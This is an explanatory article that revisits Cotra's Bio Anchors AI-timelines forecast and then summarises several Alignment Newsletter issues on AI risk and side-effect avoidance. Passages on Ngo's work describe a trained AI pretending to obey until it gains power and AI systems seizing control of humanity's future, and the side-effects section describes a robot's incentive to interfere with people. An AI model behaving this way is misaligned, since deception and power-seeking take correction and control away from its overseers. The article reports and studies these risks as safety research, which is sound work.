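(Cotra's early spending growth depends on whether one starts from AlphaStar's $1 million or from the $8 million that she thought an unpublished run might have cost. The measured total also includes the effect of longer training runs.)

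Alexander puts the combined growth Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year, between her early and late rates, and the measured growth at 10.7 times. Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. At the measured rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, rather than every two to three years as Cotra assumed. Over five years, that is a 40- to 80-fold difference. Her ceilings on algorithmic progress were probably too low as well. She assumed better algorithms could reduce the short-horizon requirement at most 100-fold by 2100, but at the measured rate this would take just over four years.

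Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mainly on the study of image classifiers. According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured rate of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old image task, while the most advanced models still had much more room to improve.

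Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the model's use of single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress, which he thought made the forecast overconfident. Using a range for each might have shown how much the forecast date depended on it.

Cotra's forecast of spending has held up better than Shah's. An Epoch AI estimate, quoted in the discussion under Crox's post, puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, at $400 million. Shah's doubts about a $1 billion run were therefore reasonable, at least for this model. But he doubted it because it implied a $10 billion project, and OpenAI already spent a total of $7 billion on compute in 2024. The spending boom also has not slowed as early as Cotra assumed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months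 since August 2024. That is more than a threefold increase each year, and cheaper hardware can explain only part of it.

Faster trends don't explain the whole error. Crox updated a model that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had published in 2023, which includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The model originally predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy by about 2040. Alexander writes that Epoch's figures move the date to 2030, but according to Crox, the faster trends move it only to late 2034.

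To reach an earlier date, Crox also lowered the model's estimate of the compute needed for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude. He estimated that AI systems in 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then calculated how much more compute doing all of them would need. With both changes, the model predicts full automation in late 2028, and his average across scenarios is 2030. He admitted that the 2.5% is hard to measure. If it is roughly right, Cotra's model was wrong about both the compute requirement and the speed of progress. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of Cotra's own changes in 2022 simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

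Alexander thought the choice of anchor made little difference because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. He also thought recent models had ruled out short horizons, because these models could already do tasks that take people hours and were still not transformative. But a model trained with a short effective horizon may learn to do much longer tasks. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, so their success at tasks that take hours is, if anything, a reason to give short horizons more weight, as Shah did.

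Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* discusses a different problem, which David Schneider-Joseph had raised in a comment on Alexander's review. Cotra estimated how 2020's algorithms compared with brains, but most of the comparisons she used, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, have little to do with machine learning. They would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Shah had noticed this risk in issue #121 but assumed that a comparison made earlier would have shown a larger gap between algorithms and brains. If Schneider-Joseph is right, the model has no firm starting point for measuring algorithmic progress, and the resulting error could make its forecast too early or too late.

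*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects the whole method. Its author accepts that multiplying rough guesses often works, because moderate errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a result that is wrong by less than a factor of five. But this fails if one guess has no connection to the answer. The author's example is the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematodes. The author thinks its inclusion should have made people suspicious of the reasoning behind the other anchors too.

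The same author argues that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted has already happened. AI models now improve partly by doing more computation while they answer a question, which Cotra's model doesn't cover. The author estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that the extra computation during answering was a one-off gain worth about two years, because it soon costs more than hiring people.

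Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, replaced the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this suggested that people start with a date and then look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be right, because the framework helps people see which assumptions matter but can't establish how much compute transformative AI needs.

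### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project still measures progress in effective compute, which combines physical computation with gains from better algorithms, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate how much of it AI needs. In a mid-2026 update, AI Futures explained that it looks at the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person. From this it estimates when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

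In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. All the authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

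The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

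The gap is partly due to differences in the questions and when they were answered. AI could transform the economy while still falling short of strong professionals in a few occupations, and the institute's panel answered in April and May, several months before the November update. But the gap is too large for wording alone to explain. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will reach the project's first milestone more than 20 years before either Cotra's original median or Shah's.

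## What else did the newsletter cover in these issues?

Cotra's report is about when transformative AI might arrive. The main items in the other issues mostly cover what could go wrong when it does and what researchers could do beforehand.

### Many AI systems, many people

Issue #118 opened with two works on the same theme. In an article on AI governance, Allan Dafoe argued that people who picture a single superintelligent system mostly worry about accidents, in which the system causes harm, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to harm others. If many AI systems spread through the economy and the armed forces instead, they may also create structural risks. For example, AI that analyses satellite images and data from undersea sensors could reveal where a country keeps its nuclear weapons, which might tempt a rival to strike first even if nobody misused the AI and it didn't malfunction.

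The other work was an interview with the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, which the Future of Life Institute (2020) released as a podcast that September. Critch discussed existential safety, by which he meant preventing literal human extinction. Most alignment research considers one AI system working for one person. Critch expected companies to solve much of that problem because doing so helps them sell products. He thought they had less reason to solve problems that arise when many systems act for many people, since no single company is to blame for the result. Similarly, a missing form can lead to a huge medical bill. The patient could have checked and the doctor's office could have sent the form, but nobody is responsible for preventing the next mistake.

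Shah compared these wider problems with intent alignment, his term for alignment in the usual sense. He estimated a 10% chance that a failure of intent alignment would cause an existential catastrophe if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. Other people had given him estimates from below 1% to 80%. He thought the wider problems might be about as dangerous. They received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much effort within the effective altruism movement, which was a reason to work on them. But intent alignment is a single technical problem, and he expected each unit of work on it to achieve more. He was unsure which to recommend to people with technical skills, but leaned towards governance for generalists.

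Shah thought Critch overestimated the chance of extinction from the wider problems, because governments and regulators already try to prevent them. In the comments, a researcher who had co-written the research agenda Critch discussed doubted that commercial incentives would solve even the one-system, one-person problem well enough or soon enough. Shah replied that this was where his 10% came from. He also admitted that nearly all his reasons for optimism assumed there would be no sudden, enormous jump in intelligence.

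The same issue carried the summary of Carlsmith's report on the brain's computation, which Cotra used.

### Environments that shape motives

The main item in issue #119 was *Shaping safer goals*, a series of posts by Richard Ngo, then at DeepMind. It considers AI systems that become intelligent by competing and cooperating in a simulated world. If developers reward the systems for gathering virtual food, they might learn to communicate, form coalitions and work out the physics of their world. These skills would matter far more than the food, but the reward function wouldn't directly specify any of them, so developers would have to influence the systems' motives through the design of the environment.

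One danger is that a system learns to amass resources because this helped throughout its training. If developers then briefly train it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself, it could abandon its old goal or pretend to obey until it has more power. Ngo thought it would more likely pretend, because that takes only one extra inference, while abandoning the goal means undoing what long training has reinforced.

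Ngo mainly proposed putting human instructions into the simulated world and rewarding systems heavily for obeying them. Many of the instructions should conflict with the systems' existing motives, so that the systems don't learn to obey just as another way to get food. A reader objected that a system that already wants to survive might still learn to obey only as a means of surviving. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped it would help to start early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the very end.

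Ngo called the ideas "speculative brainstorming". Nicholas, the contributor who summarised them, wanted experiments to show that they work with current machine learning. Shah found this route to advanced AI plausible and important. He didn't particularly expect the proposals to be very useful, but he wasn't confident they would be useless.

### The history of the ideas

Issue #120 reviewed *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian's book on machine learning and human values. Shah (2020) posted a longer version of the review on 6 October, and the episode list of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates the issue to 7 October. The book first covers failures of existing systems, then the history of reinforcement learning, and then efforts to give AI systems objectives that match what people want.

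One of the passages Shah chose is closely related to Ngo's posts. It describes a simulation by the researchers Ackley and Littman, in which creatures inherited their reward functions, with random mutations, and learned during their lives how to get more reward. Many evolved a liking for trees, where they could hide from predators. The reward function worked well only while the creatures were bad at pursuing it. As they got better, they stopped leaving the trees and starved. They starved only after they were old enough to reproduce, so evolution did not remove the trait.

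Another passage describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at low risk. It learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did fare better, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the mistake because they could read the model's rules. A neural network trained on the same records had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it.

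Shah already knew most of the ideas in the book and enjoyed it mainly for its stories of how people came to develop them. He compared it to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read.

### Ngo's argument for existential risk

The main item in the issue a week after Cotra's report was again by Ngo. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) tried to make the case for AI risk without taking earlier authors' claims for granted. He started from what he called the second species argument. Humans have much more control over the future than other animals do, largely because of their intelligence. If they build AI systems far more intelligent than themselves, they could lose that control.

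The report, *AGI safety from first principles*, is about 15,000 words long and devotes a section to each of four premises:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. These systems will be autonomous and pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. As a result, they will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo defined intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks, whether or not a system is motivated to do them. Developers can train a system on many separate tasks, as they did with most AI in 2020, but the system then can't do tasks it hasn't practised. They can also train it to develop general skills that it can apply to a new task with little or no practice. Humans learn this way, and GPT-3 did to some extent. These two approaches are ends of a spectrum. Ngo thought general skills were particularly necessary for jobs with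 little training data, such as running a company. Cotra's argument for long horizons depends on a similar need for systems that learn new skills quickly.

Such systems could overtake humans partly because they are easy to copy, and many copies could work together and learn from one another. The systems would also be easier to modify than human brains and could help improve their own training.

Intelligence alone doesn't make a system seek power, so the second premise also requires it to have goals. The usual formal definition treats an agent as something that maximises expected utility, but this is little help, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Ngo instead listed six properties that make a system more goal-directed:

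- It is aware of itself as part of the world.
- It plans, comparing many possible courses of action.
- It judges actions by their consequences.
- It cares about consequences that are far away or far in the future.
- It is coherent, with all its parts working towards the same plan.
- It is flexible and adapts its plans when circumstances change.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. For instance, a scheduling assistant might plan very well but have goals that cover only today's appointments. Ngo wanted a definition that allowed for such systems. He found it hard to say whether current training methods would produce all six properties, but one reason to expect many of them is that intellectual work may require them. Scientific research, for example, is hard to do well without planning and adapting.

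Ngo also considered goals as concepts that a system learns in training and later pursues over much longer periods. To use this idea in a forecast, researchers would have to predict which concepts a system will learn and which of them will become long-term goals, and they didn't know how to do either.

For the third premise, Ngo asked whether developers could align such systems. Shah picked out five reasons why they might fail. People may not recognise good behaviour, and human values are complex. Gaining influence may help a system succeed in training, which would then reinforce influence-seeking. Different goals can produce the same behaviour, and training data that distinguishes them is hard to create. Finally, inspecting a network's internal workings could reveal its goals, but this looked very difficult.

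If alignment fails, AI systems might gradually gain influence as people hand over more decisions, or one system might get far enough ahead to seize control. Whether they succeed depends on how quickly AI improves from human-level to much greater intelligence, how well people understand what the systems are doing, how much people restrict what the systems can do once in use, and how well people coordinate. Slower improvement would give people more time to notice problems.

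The third premise is the easiest to dispute, and Shah later disputed it. In the interview with Wiblin, he said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default have goals catastrophically different from humanity's. The five reasons describe ways training could go wrong, but they don't show that it usually will go wrong. If a system behaves well throughout a varied training process, it may have learned the goal its developers intended. Ngo's defenders can reply that even an unlikely risk can be worth preventing. A 10% risk, Shah's own estimate in 2020, would justify a great deal of work.

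Shah's opinion in issue #122 was consistent with both positions. He called Ngo's report a good updated case for AI risk, focused on systems that developers train with machine learning, though he would have made somewhat different points. He thought the report was enough to show that humanity has work to do if it wants aligned AI. The four premises, if all true, would support a much stronger conclusion.

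### Keeping future tasks possible

The same issue covered a more technical safety paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a way to stop AI systems from doing unnecessary damage. All five researchers, including Ngo, worked at DeepMind, and they thanked Shah in the paper for comments on drafts. Shah's warning about his new employer therefore applies particularly to this summary.

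A designer can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but can't list everything the robot should avoid on the way, such as breaking a vase. One earlier solution was to reward the robot for being able to return everything to its starting state. This doesn't work if the task itself is irreversible. A robot that has broken eggs for an omelette has already lost this reward, so the reward no longer discourages it from doing further damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

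Krakovna and colleagues' method treats the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown, but it will take place in the same surroundings. If the robot breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. In each state s, the robot receives an extra reward for the future tasks it could still do:

extra reward = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one state of the world, and F(i) is the probability of that task. The researchers made every possible state equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s) is γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps the robot would need to finish task i. If chance affects N, Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ. Slower tasks therefore count for less, and impossible ones don't count. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. β sets how much future tasks count, and the researchers chose the highest value at which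 the robot still completed its current task.

On its own, this reward encourages the robot to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat some sushi, any future task that involves the sushi will soon be impossible, so the robot can get more reward by taking the sushi away.

The paper shows how general this is using a world with only two states. The world starts in state 0 and moves irreversibly to state 1 unless the robot prevents it. Preventing the move keeps both states reachable, which benefits the robot whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1). When γ is 0.99, the robot benefits unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as state 0 to be the next goal.

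To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot's behaviour with a baseline policy, which represents what would happen by default. This usually means doing nothing. They calculate s′, the state the world would be in if the robot had followed the baseline from the start. In a world without chance, they then replace Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of two values:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

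The robot now gets no reward for preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. The example below assumes that γ is 0.9 and that any future task still possible takes five steps, so each is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| What the robot does | Value with the robot's action, Vᵢ(s) | Value by default, Vᵢ(s′) | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the person eat the sushi | 0 | 0 | 0 |
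| Takes the sushi away | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Goes round the vase | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The baseline removes the 0.59 reward the robot would otherwise earn for taking the sushi, but the robot still earns a reward for protecting the vase. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as any case where, with no reward for the current task, some other policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline does. They prove that their corrected reward never creates this incentive in environments without randomness.

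They tested the method in gridworlds, simple simulations on a board of squares. The program took the sushi off a conveyor belt in every run without the baseline and in none with it. In another test, where a box blocked the way, the program rewarded only for reversibility pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck for good. The future-task program took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside. The exact calculation needed too much memory for the largest puzzle, so they approximated it with a neural network. This version caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for a program without any extra reward.

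The baseline runs from the beginning of the task, whereas some earlier methods restart it at every step. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline restarts once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome and the robot has no reason to close the door. With a baseline that starts before the door was opened, the default outcome is an intact vase, so the robot has a reason to close the door.

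However, this can also make a robot undo its own work. In an example from earlier research, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back to reduce its impact. Krakovna and colleagues left it to the designer to prevent this, who should reward the robot for the vase being off the belt rather than for removing it.

The NeurIPS conference published its reviewers' comments on *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). One reviewer asked how to choose the baseline, since a self-driving car that does nothing won't get anywhere. The paper's answer is that the baseline only has to show what would happen without the robot's actions and doesn't have to be a good strategy. But the paper assumes that somebody has already supplied a baseline. The same reviewer wondered why anyone who already knew the best policy for every future task would need help specifying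 rewards. Another reviewer pointed out that a robot in a museum would learn to avoid every statue only if the future tasks involved all of them.

Shah liked the attempt to derive such a method from simple principles, and found it encouraging that the results resembled those of earlier methods. In a deterministic environment, the corrected reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna had helped develop. The paper's main contribution is therefore a better explanation of why this kind of penalty works.

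### Shorter items and issue #123

Issue #122 also included a post by Mark Xu on the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations. Xu explained why its predictions might systematically serve somebody else's aims when people use it to make decisions. John Wentworth asked how developers could get GPT-3 to write detective stories using a simple model that only roughly recognises them. The aim was to draw on GPT-3's own, presumably better, idea of what a detective story is. Shah was a big fan of such problems, in which a weak model stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI.

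A paper on measurement in AI policy summarised a 2019 workshop at Stanford, where participants struggled even to define AI precisely enough to combine data about it. Flo, who wrote the newsletter's summary, asked how anyone could forecast AI's progress accurately if they couldn't measure it. The question also applies to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress.

The last issue of the month, #123, is titled "Inferring what is valuable in order to align recommender systems" in Shah's list. Recommender systems select which posts or videos to show people, and clicks are much easier to measure than what users value.
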